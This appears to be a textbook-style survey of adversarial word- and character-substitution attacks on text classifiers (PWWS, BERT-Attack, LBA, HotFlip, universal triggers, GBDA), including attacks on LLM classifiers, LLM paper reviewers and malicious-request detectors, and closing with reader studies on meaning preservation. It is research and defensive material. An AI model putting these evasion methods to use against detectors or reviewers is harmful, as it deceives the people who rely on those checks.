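A word may matter a great deal to the classifier and still be a bad place to start, because none of its synonyms has much effect. TextFooler finds this out only after it has tried them. Probability-weighted word saliency (PWWS), which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes both into account before it sets the order:

H(w) = softmax(S)_w · ΔP(w)

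S(w), the word's saliency, is how much the classifier's confidence falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. ΔP(w) is how much it falls when the word's best synonym replaces it. The softmax raises e to the power of each word's saliency and divides by the sum of these values, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose hiding one word lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.4, but replacing it with its best synonym lowers confidence by only 0.02. For another word, the drops are 0.3 and 0.25. Leaving out the division that both scores share, the words score e^0.4 × 0.02 = 0.03 and e^0.3 × 0.25 = 0.34. PWWS therefore changes the second word first, while a ranking by deletion would probably start with the first. However, PWWS has to test synonyms for every word before it makes any change, even for words it will never replace.

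PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. People compiled these groups, so they contain fewer false synonyms than a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding do. But a word with several senses belongs to several groups, and WordNet doesn't indicate which sense a given sentence uses.

### Asking a language model for replacements

BERT was trained partly to fill in blanks, so it can generate words that suit a particular sentence. BERT-Attack, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses these words to attack classifiers built on BERT. It ranks each word in a sentence by how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls when a blank replaces the word. It then runs the sentence through BERT and takes the most probable words at each important position as candidates. Finally, it replaces words greedily, much like TextFooler.

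The candidates depend on context, which helps with words that have several senses. In "he went to the bank to deposit a cheque", a language model is unlikely to suggest "shore". However, a word can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning. "The acting was terrible" is as fluent as "the acting was superb", so the attacker still needs to filter out replacements that change the meaning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that replacements suggested by a language model read much better than those chosen using gradients and still fool models that score texts.

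Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) compared BERT-Attack with a less greedy search in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. BeamAttack also gets its candidates from a language model but keeps several partly altered texts at each step. With a beam of two, it would keep two versions of the invented review, one with "poignant" and one with "stirring", try replacements for "funny" in each, and keep the best two results. Once it has found enough texts that fool the classifier, it returns the one closest to the original.

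The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT and against RoBERTa, a related model that had already trained on adversarial examples.

| Task | BERT-Attack on BERT | BeamAttack on BERT | BERT-Attack on RoBERTa | BeamAttack on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 96% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 98% | 32% | 97% |
| Fact-checking | 77% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Rumours | 44% | 80% | 41% | 87% |
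| COVID-19 misinformation | 74% | 98% | 68% | 100% |

Fazla and colleagues also let their attack delete words, so the beam is not the only difference. The attack needed many queries, about twice as many as a genetic algorithm when attacking BERT on rumours. The high rates are also weak evidence that the altered texts kept their meaning. In a separate check of texts mostly aimed at RoBERTa, human raters found that only 7% did.

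### When only the label is visible

Many commercial services return a label without the confidence score that TextFooler needs to rank words. In the invented review, deleting "moving" changes the label, but deleting any other word leaves it at "positive", so the attacker can't tell whether "funny" matters more than "film".

Most label-only attacks therefore start by replacing words at random until the label changes. This usually damages the text badly, so they then repair it while checking that the label stays wrong. If eight replacements fooled the classifier, for example, the attacker puts back one original word and queries again. If the label is still wrong, the original word stays. If the correct label returns, the attacker restores the replacement and tries another word.

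Each check requires a query, which costs money, and thousands of nearly identical texts may attract attention. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed *LBA* to make better use of a small number of queries. It starts with the same random replacements and repairs. It then repeatedly picks one of the altered words at random, selects another synonym for it and decides whether to query the classifier with the new version.

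The decision depends on a score with two factors. One is how often changes at that position have fooled the classifier so far. If changes to one word have fooled it twice, changes to a second word once and changes to a third never, a softmax gives the words weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other factor is the quality of the text. Half of the quality score depends on how few words differ from the original, a quarter on sentence similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The formula as printed rewards less fluent text, probably by mistake.

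LBA divides the new version's score by the current version's, so scores of 0.3 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.6. Leaving aside a correction for similarity, the attack accepts the new version if this ratio exceeds a random number, which would happen 60% of the time with random numbers between 0 and 1. It queries the classifier only after accepting a version, so rejected versions use no queries. Because it sometimes accepts a worse version and can return to any altered word, it is less likely than a greedy search to get stuck.

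Guo, Zhong and colleagues based their query budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler needed. They allowed 50, 100 or 150 queries for short film reviews, where the average was 110, and 400, 700 or 1,000 for long ones, where it was 733. The table shows results against BERT for the smallest and largest budgets. All the label-only methods have the same success rate because they share a starting procedure, so they differ only in how well they repair the text.

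| Reviews and budget | TextFooler success | Label-only success | Words changed, best earlier label-only method | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 50 queries | 13.7% | 90.7% | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| Short, 150 queries | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| Long, 400 queries | 40.3% | 87.3% | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| Long, 1,000 queries | 75.0% | 93.3% | 8.8% | 3.7% |

The label-only attacks succeed more often than TextFooler, even though they see less of the classifier's output, because TextFooler uses a query on every word before it replaces any, while they start replacing words at once. They also accept much larger changes at the start, whereas TextFooler rejects any replacement that makes the sentence too different. The success rates therefore show that hiding the scores offers little protection against an attacker who can make a few hundred queries, but not that it is useless.

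LBA's advantage over earlier methods is largest when texts are long and queries are few. On short reviews with 150 queries, the share of words it changes is only about 2 percentage points lower, or roughly one fewer changed word for every two reviews.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of repairing a badly damaged one. It looks for a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a group, the attack leaves those words fixed, alters the others at random and counts how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same in 19 of 20 altered copies, the estimate for that group is 95%. In a film review that contained the phrase "great character interaction", "great" alone fell short of the required threshold, but "great" and "character" together reached it. The attack then replaces those words with near-synonyms.

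The attack gives more queries to groups whose estimates are close to the decision threshold, since testing every group equally would waste queries. It allocates them using a method from the study of slot machines with unknown odds. Before it starts, it also masks words at random and skips texts whose label rarely changes. Liang and colleagues report that, with a limit of 100 queries per text, the attack gets better results than seven earlier label-only attacks, which did not include LBA.

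### Large language models as classifiers

A user can ask a large language model to classify a text, for example to label a review as positive or negative, without training it further. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have attacked such classifiers, but they tested models from March 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues ran their label-only attack on three language models with the smallest query budgets, 50 for short film reviews and 200 for Yelp reviews. The table gives the success rate, with the share of words LBA changed in brackets.

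| Model | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, for comparison | 90.7% (14.0%) | 97.1% (8.2%) |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 89.6% (14.9%) | 63.1% (12.9%) |
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 96.6% (11.4%) | 74.7% (9.8%) |
| A GPT-4o-mini variant | 71.7% (19.8%) | 50.7% (22.3%) |

The GPT model was the hardest to fool and needed the most changes. On Yelp, the attack failed against it about half the time, and when it worked it had replaced more than a fifth of the words. Some of the attack's replacements are hard to defend as synonyms, such as changing "top notch" service to "top buttocks" in a review that fooled LLaMA 2.

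Texts altered to fool BERT mostly don't fool GPT-4o, a larger model. Its accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7% on Yelp reviews and from 93.3% to 91.9% on long film reviews. On short film reviews it fell from 91.5% to 66.2%, but volunteers labelled only about 70% of a similar set correctly, so many of those reviews had probably lost their original meaning.

Word substitution also lowers scores on knowledge tests. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) used BAE to alter 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They changed the question and the instructions but not the four answers. Accuracy fell from 74% to 52% for Qwen2-7B, from 69% to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 59% to 47% for Mistral-7B. The Qwen2-7B result is the least certain of the three, because in another experiment in the same paper BAE lowered that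 model's accuracy only to 69%.

These drops are far smaller than BERT's on film reviews, perhaps partly because fewer words in a factual question can be replaced without changing the answer. The attack needs the model's probability for each answer, which Dubrovsky and colleagues read directly from models on their own computers. The damage was partly specific to the model attacked. Questions altered to fool Qwen2-7B lowered its accuracy by 22 points but lowered the other two models' accuracy by only 8 or 9.

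Edits made without a search rarely fool larger models. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier method called PromptAttack has a language model add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase the text, with no information about why the classifier gave its answer. It succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases. Sultana and colleagues did not run a search like TextFooler's, which tests many replacements and keeps the ones that help, so word substitution may still work on these models.

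Sultana and colleagues' own method uses feedback but rewrites the whole text. One language model explains the classifier's answer, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third uses them to rewrite the text. A fourth checks that the meaning is close enough, and the cycle runs for up to eight rounds. The attack succeeded in 47% to 97% of cases against GPT-4o and 61% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. They acknowledge that some rewritten comments were less aggressive than the originals. A hate-speech detector is right to pass a comment that is no longer hateful, so the highest success rates probably overstate how well the attack works.

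### Large language models as reviewers

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested TextFooler and BERT-Attack on four language models that scored research papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each model gave each paper eight scores from 1 to 10, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and the attacker tried to raise the total.

A paper has too many words to test them all. The attack therefore has the model review the unaltered paper, finds wording that the review shares with the paper, and changes words only there. It considers at most the 50 most important words, with up to 15 replacements each.

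| Model | TextFooler success | Average gain in total score | BERT-Attack success | Average gain in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 3.8 | 87% | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 4.7 | 89% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 3.0 | 71% | 2.4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.9 | 90% | 4.2 |

Success here is a much weaker result than on BERT, although the rates look as high. An attack succeeded if it raised the total by at least 1 point out of a possible 80, so moving a single score from 6 to 7 was enough. The attacks made an average of 47 to 66 queries per paper and kept the version with the highest total.

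The models' settings also allowed some randomness, so the same paper can get different scores on different runs. If the total for an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 50 runs would be about 2.2 points above the average without any attack. Lin and colleagues found the gains statistically significant, but picking the best of many runs can produce a significant gain by itself. Scoring the unchanged paper just as many times and keeping its best total for comparison would show how much the changed words contributed.

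Some of the replacements would also change what a paper claims. In one example, BERT-Attack turned "implicit relation discovery" into "explicit relation discovery", which is just as fluent but describes the opposite kind of method. A careful reviewer might have good reason to score the paper differently.

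## Using gradients to choose letters and words

TextFooler deletes words one at a time to find out which ones matter. An attacker who knows the classifier's parameters can skip this, because one backward pass gives the gradient of the loss for every word. But the attacker still has to use the gradient to choose among real letters or words.

### Why a gradient step lands between words

A classifier that reads words first looks up each word's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a film-review classifier whose table held 10,000 words with 128 numbers each. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, so an attacker can run FGSM or PGD on a word's vector as if it were a row of pixels.

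Almost any brightness is a valid pixel value, but only 10,000 points in that 128-dimensional space are words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that a vector with noise added typically no longer matches any word in the dictionary. The attacker can't submit such a vector because the classifier accepts only text.

### Adding noise and rounding to the nearest word

The simplest fix is to replace the noisy vector with the nearest real word, but this rounding can undo the attack. In an invented two-dimensional example, "fine" is at (1.0, 1.0), "decent" at (1.2, 1.4) and "passable" at (2.2, 0.6). The gradient of the loss at "fine" is (2, 0), so the attacker should move right to increase the loss.

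A step of 0.3 reaches (1.3, 1.0). The nearest word is still "fine", so the text doesn't change. A step of 0.6 reaches (1.6, 1.0), which is 0.57 from "decent" and 0.60 from "fine", so the attacker writes "decent". The step should have raised the loss by about 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. But "decent" is only 0.2 to the right of "fine", so rounding to it cuts the estimated increase by two-thirds, to 0.4.

*RNN-Test* (2019) lengthens the step until the nearest word differs from the original. This guarantees that the word changes, but the gradient becomes less reliable as the step gets longer, and the new word is less likely to have a similar meaning.

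Rounding every word in a text at once treats all words as equally vulnerable and produces what *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls word salad. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), Xu, Zhong and colleagues tested this approach on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. Adding noise and then rounding lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 96.8% to 72.7%. But the altered reviews scored only 2.7 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, so almost none of the original wording remained. Another attack also rounds but replaces words one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable. It lowered accuracy to 75.3% with a BLEU score of 41.2.

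Papernot and colleagues had avoided rounding by using only the signs of the gradient, which show whether each of the 128 numbers that represent a word should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. The attack picks the dictionary word whose differences from the original best match those signs. For example, if the signs are (+, −, +), a word that differs by (0.4, −0.1, 0.9) matches all three, while one that differs by (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) matches only two.

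Changing an average of 9 words in reviews of 71 words fooled the network on all 2,000 reviews. However, the network had trained on these reviews. Without an attack, it was 100% accurate on them but only 78% accurate on new ones. The method also doesn't preserve meaning or grammar, and one altered review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) rated the method's success rate as low in a comparison where it changed randomly chosen words.

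*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts the noise itself to directions that lead from a word towards other real words. The attacker finds the word with the largest perturbation and replaces it with the word in that direction. In one text, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. Unrestricted noise rarely produced successful adversarial texts like this one.

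### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, left out the noise and used the gradient to rank real replacements. Their main target was a classifier that reads characters. Each character enters the network as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the place of the chosen character and 0 everywhere else. Changing the character a into b subtracts 1 from the entry for a and adds 1 to the entry for b. If v is this change and J is the loss, then

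J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

All other entries of v are zero, so the estimate is the gradient at the new character minus the gradient at the old one. The entry for b is 0 in the original text, but the network can still compute how the loss would change if that entry rose slightly.

Suppose the attacker wants to change the last letter of "goal" in a sports story. Using invented numbers, the gradient for "l" is 0.3, and the other values are as follows.

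| New letter | Gradient | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 1.5 | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.5 |
| x | 1.1 | 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8 | 1.4 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 | 0.1 |

HotFlip would pick "q", although "x" raises the loss almost three times as much. The estimate also has the wrong sign for "z". These errors occur because the gradient is the slope at the starting point, while a swap changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The slope may flatten along the way, as it does for "q", or steepen, as it does for "x".

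The estimates are still useful because they take little compute. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps. Measuring the true effect of each would take 13,800 queries, but one forward and one backward pass give all the estimates.

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each edit as a series of swaps. Inserting an "x" to turn "goal" into "goxal" changes the third letter from "a" to "x", the fourth from "l" to "a" and the empty fifth place to "l". The estimate adds up the three differences. Because this sum would favor edits that involve more swaps, HotFlip divides it by √(2N), where N is the number of swaps. In this example, the divisor is √6, or about 2.45.

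### Beam search

One swap is often not enough, and each swap changes the gradient for the next. HotFlip therefore uses beam search, as BeamAttack does, but ranks the swaps by gradient. With a beam of two, the attacker makes the two most promising swaps separately and computes a new gradient for each resulting text. The attacker then scores each pair of swaps by adding the estimate for the first to the new estimate for the second, keeps the two highest-scoring pairs, and continues from there.

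A beam search of width b with r swaps takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes, so a beam of 10 with 10 swaps takes about 100 of each. Measuring the true loss of every candidate at every step would take about b × r × L × |V| queries, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For the same search on 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, that is about 1.4 million queries.

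### Results on a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a network that sorts AG News articles into four topics. They used a beam size of 10 and let the attack change at most 10% of the characters. They also rejected any change that produced a word in the vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning.

Using swaps alone, the attack succeeded on 98.2% of texts. In one article, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

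In a separate test on a tenth of the articles, the attack could also insert and delete characters. It succeeded only if the classifier gave the wrong label with confidence at or above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters on average. Even with a threshold of 0.9, it succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. Most people could still sort the altered articles correctly, with a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for the originals.

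A network that reads characters is vulnerable partly because it computes a vector for any string of letters, including misspellings. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words nearest to its new vector included "moral" and "coral". A network that reads whole words would treat "loral" as an unknown word.

### Swapping whole words

The same estimate works for words. A word's one-hot vector selects its embedding from the table, so the gradient for a word is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient at the input vector. The estimated change in loss is therefore

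(e_b − e_a) · ∇ₑJ

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new words. In the two-dimensional example, this gives 0.4 for "decent" and 2.4 for "passable". HotFlip would choose "passable", which rounding missed because it was too far from the end of the step.

But "passable" is also further from "fine", so the estimate for it is less reliable. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) therefore allows a word to change only into one of its ten nearest neighbours. This makes the estimate more accurate and the new word more likely to be related in meaning.

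Changing a word is more likely to alter a sentence's meaning than changing a letter. In a positive review, for example, the most effective swap may be "good" to "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out changes to very common words and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, equal to 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. One of them changed the classifier's label from negative to positive by replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark about the film's name.

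This figure is probably low mostly because of the constraints. Xu and colleagues mention no such constraints for their word version of HotFlip, which lowered a classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 78.8% to 30.1% by changing one word per review. TextFooler, which checks similarity, lowered it to 49.9% with one word. HotFlip was also faster, taking 0.06 seconds per review compared with TextFooler's 0.5.

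On the Yelp reviews, HotFlip lowered accuracy to 75.3% and had a BLEU score of 80.0, compared with 41.2 for the better of the two rounding attacks. People still judged most of these altered reviews to be poor paraphrases, so a text can share most of its words with the original without keeping its meaning.

### Triggers that work on any text

An attacker can also average the gradient over many texts to find a short phrase that misleads the classifier whatever text follows it. Such a phrase is a universal perturbation made of words, and Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) called it a universal trigger in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*.

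Their search starts by putting "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It then computes ḡ, the average gradient of the loss for the target label, at each trigger word. To replace a trigger word with embedding eᵢ, it looks for the word whose embedding e′ gives the lowest value of

(e′ − eᵢ) · ḡ

This is HotFlip's estimate, but the attacker picks the lowest value because a lower loss makes the target label more likely. Checking the whole vocabulary takes one dot product per word. A beam search then tests the best few candidates for each position by their true loss on the batch, and the process repeats with new batches. Wallace and colleagues also tried PGD on the embeddings, but the search with HotFlip's estimate converged faster.

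They attacked a recurrent network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They banned sentiment words from the trigger, because putting a word like "amazing" in front of a negative review would make the attack too easy. For positive reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes". The table shows how the trigger's length affects accuracy on these reviews.

| Length of trigger | Accuracy on positive reviews |
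|---|---|
| No trigger | 86.2% |
| One word | 46% |
| Three words | 29.1% |
| Ten words | 13% |

For negative reviews, the trigger "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%.

A single word was enough to fool models on SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it lowered the accuracy of three models from about 90% to 0.5% or less. That word could also make a person see a contradiction, so it is not clearly a fair attack. But "championship", which is not a negation, also lowered accuracy to below 1%. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers match known biases in the dataset, so the models had apparently learned to associate certain words with certain answers.

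The search used gradients from only two of the three models, but the third was just as vulnerable. This is a fairly weak test of transfer, because the third model had the same design as one of the other two and differed from it in its word embeddings.

Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to a review probably doesn't change what people think the reviewer meant, but they would notice it, and a simple filter for unlikely word sequences could catch it. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and Peng (2021) therefore looked for triggers that read naturally, to show that such attacks can be harder to detect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim for sentiment classifiers.

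### Replacing a choice with probabilities

HotFlip estimates the effect of a whole swap from the gradient at the start of it. GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead adjusts the probability of each token, which can change gradually.

The attacker keeps a matrix of scores with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. At the start, the original token in each position has a score of 12 or 15 and all others have 0. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. The attacker then adjusts the scores until texts drawn from these probabilities fool the classifier.

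Drawing a token is again an all-or-nothing step that blocks the gradient. GBDA therefore uses Gumbel-softmax, a smooth stand-in for the random draw. In each position, token j gets the weight

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T)

Here θⱼ is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. The random noise gⱼ equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.

For example, a position might have three candidates, "good" with a score of 2, "fine" with 1 and "dull" with 0. Their softmax probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the three random numbers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37.

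| Token | Score plus noise | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 0.5 | Weight at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.81 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| fine | 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| dull | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.000 |

This draw picks "fine" even though "good" has the higher score. Over many draws, each token is picked at a rate equal to its softmax probability, which is 24% for "fine".

The weights change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through them. At T = 0.5, raising the score of "fine" by 0.1 raises its weight from 0.79 to 0.82. At T = 0.1, the same change raises it by less than 0.001. A low temperature therefore brings the weights closer to a real choice but gives the attacker a much weaker gradient in a draw like this one.

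The classifier receives the weighted average of the three embeddings. This average lies between words, like the noisy vectors earlier. But the attacker doesn't have to round it to the nearest word, because the finished text comes from sampling real tokens from the final probabilities. Some of these texts may fail, so the attacker samples several and checks them.

Two earlier attacks had also used Gumbel-softmax. Yang and colleagues trained a network to choose which words to change and what to replace them with, so that it could alter new texts quickly. Changing two words per film review this way lowered a classifier's accuracy by 25%, while their slower search, which didn't use gradients, lowered it by 75%. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) combined Gumbel-softmax with PGD to make translation models produce outputs 50 times as long as the input.

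### Keeping the text fluent and similar

Because everything in GBDA is smooth, the attacker can add penalties for bad text to the objective:

margin loss + λ₁ · fluency penalty + λ₂ · similarity penalty

The margin loss is the untargeted form of the loss in Carlini and Wagner's image attack. For the fluency penalty, a language model predicts each token's probability from the tokens before it, and the penalty is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6, while one with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2.

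The similarity penalty is 1 minus BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text. It compares tokens using vectors that depend on context, and gives rare tokens more weight. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attack replaces the first with a token whose similarity to it is 0.9. If the other two match perfectly, the score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.95, and the penalty is 0.05. Guo and colleagues multiply the penalty by λ₂, which they set between 20 and 200, so this change would add between 1 and 10 to the objective.

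Without the fluency penalty, the attack on a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission". Adding the penalty made the story read smoothly, but it then described accession talks with Barcelona.

### Results and transfer to other models

Guo and colleagues took 100 gradient steps per text, averaging each step over ten draws. They then drew up to 100 texts and stopped when one fooled the classifier. The whole process took about 20 seconds per text. On AG News, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%.

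They also tested whether an attacker could fool BERT without access to its parameters. They adjusted the scores using a classifier built from GPT-2, an older language model, then sampled up to 1,000 texts to try on BERT. The table shows BERT's accuracy after the attack on 1,000 texts per task, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Task | No attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
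|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) |

Knowing BERT's parameters helped, but searches without gradients had already removed most of its accuracy. On AG News, the white-box attack had a clearer advantage in keeping the altered text similar to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for BERT-Attack and 0.57 for TextFooler.

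The transfer attack needs only BERT's predicted label, while BERT-Attack and TextFooler need its confidence scores. On Yelp, the transfer attack even did better than the white-box attack, probably because it could try ten times as many texts and its texts were less similar to the originals (a similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.92).

The success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. If each draw had only a 2% chance of fooling BERT, at least one of 100 independent draws would fool it 87% of the time. These results therefore don't show that a single text made on GPT-2 usually fools BERT.

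The same approach worked on other models. Accuracy on long film reviews fell from 95.2% to 17.4% for RoBERTa and from 93.8% to 12.1% for XLNet. On AG News, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 7.5% for ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

TextFooler's examples transferred poorly to other models. Xu and colleagues noticed that it changes as few words as possible and leaves the text only just across the boundary between two labels. That boundary may lie elsewhere in another model. GBDA's margin loss requires a wrong label's raw score to lead by 3 to 10, so its texts should end up further across. Guo and colleagues also found that a weaker similarity penalty improves transfer because it allows more aggressive changes.

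GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. It is also wasteful, since it has to adjust 1.5 million scores for a text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000, even though it usually changes only a few tokens.

The classifier splits the finished text into tokens again, and these may differ from the tokens the attack chose. For example, the attack might choose "jui" and "cy", and the classifier might read "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail. The accuracy figures already include its effect.

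### Gradient attacks on text classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The A2T-MLM attack uses gradients to rank the words in a text and a language model to find replacements that fit the context. *WADBERT* (2026) tests A2T-MLM and four black-box attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, on a classifier that detects malicious web requests. The classifier's accuracy under attack ranged from 63% to 84%. It held up reasonably well against the black-box attacks but less well against A2T-MLM.

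These figures may overstate the danger, because some of the altered requests that got past the classifier may be harmless. A web request has to follow strict rules to work, and the paper points out that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or harmful.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) tests detectors of machine-written text with several attacks, including T-PGD, which goes back to adding noise to embeddings. T-PGD then turns the noisy vectors into text with a language model trained to fill in blanks, instead of rounding each vector to the nearest word. The choice of each word can therefore depend on the rest of the sentence. The attack doesn't query the detector while it searches, so its gradients have to come from another model.

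Researchers are also applying stricter standards to the altered text and testing more languages. *Breaking BERT* (2025), a gradient attack on a classifier of Twitter posts, counts a spelling error as a loss of fluency, so most of HotFlip's character changes would fail its standard. *destroR* (2025) tests Bangla classifiers with word swaps, paraphrases and texts translated into another language and back.

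Researchers have also applied token-gradient search to chat models, and *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, includes HotFlip alongside its successors.

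## Whether altered texts keep their meaning

Researchers who design word-swapping attacks report that people usually judge the altered texts the same way as the originals. Critics found in their own reader studies that the changes had altered the meaning of many texts or made them look damaged, and that attacks rarely succeed when they have to preserve meaning. The two sides disagree largely because they asked readers different questions.

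### Four tests that can disagree

An altered text can keep its correct label, keep its meaning, stay grammatical or pass unnoticed without doing the others. If someone changes "comedy" to "thriller" in a glowing film review, the review is still positive but its meaning has changed. More rarely, a change keeps the meaning but alters the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine this happening when "why" is changed to "wherefore" in a text given to a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English.

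They also collected failures from TextFooler, the attack that greedily replaces important words with near neighbours. It turned "a grating, emaciated flick" into "a grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical but still sounds like a complaint. It turned "great character interaction" into "gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but odd enough to make readers suspicious. It also turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", which loses the original meaning.

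### The attackers' own studies

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers judge 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI sentence pairs. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI pairs. They also rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the ratings averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Grammar ratings fell only slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI.

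The lower agreement on SNLI makes sense. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" doesn't. As Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a model is right to change its answer when "girl" replaces "kid".

HotFlip's letter changes barely affected how well people sorted news texts by topic. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this on 600 texts, half of them altered, and had at least three crowd workers classify each one. This is good evidence that people can understand text despite a few misspellings, but we can infer little from it about word swaps.

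### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues suspected that people call two texts "similar" whenever the texts share most of their words. So they showed crowd workers the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly the workers agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

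TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the 2018 genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4, the rating for "agree". The wording probably explains part of the difference from Jin and colleagues' 0.91, but the settings may have differed too. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words as 0.5, while the original paper gives 0.7.

The altered texts also did poorly on the other tests. LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Workers shown a mix of original and altered film reviews judged 57% of the altered ones and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered.

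### How far success falls under stricter settings

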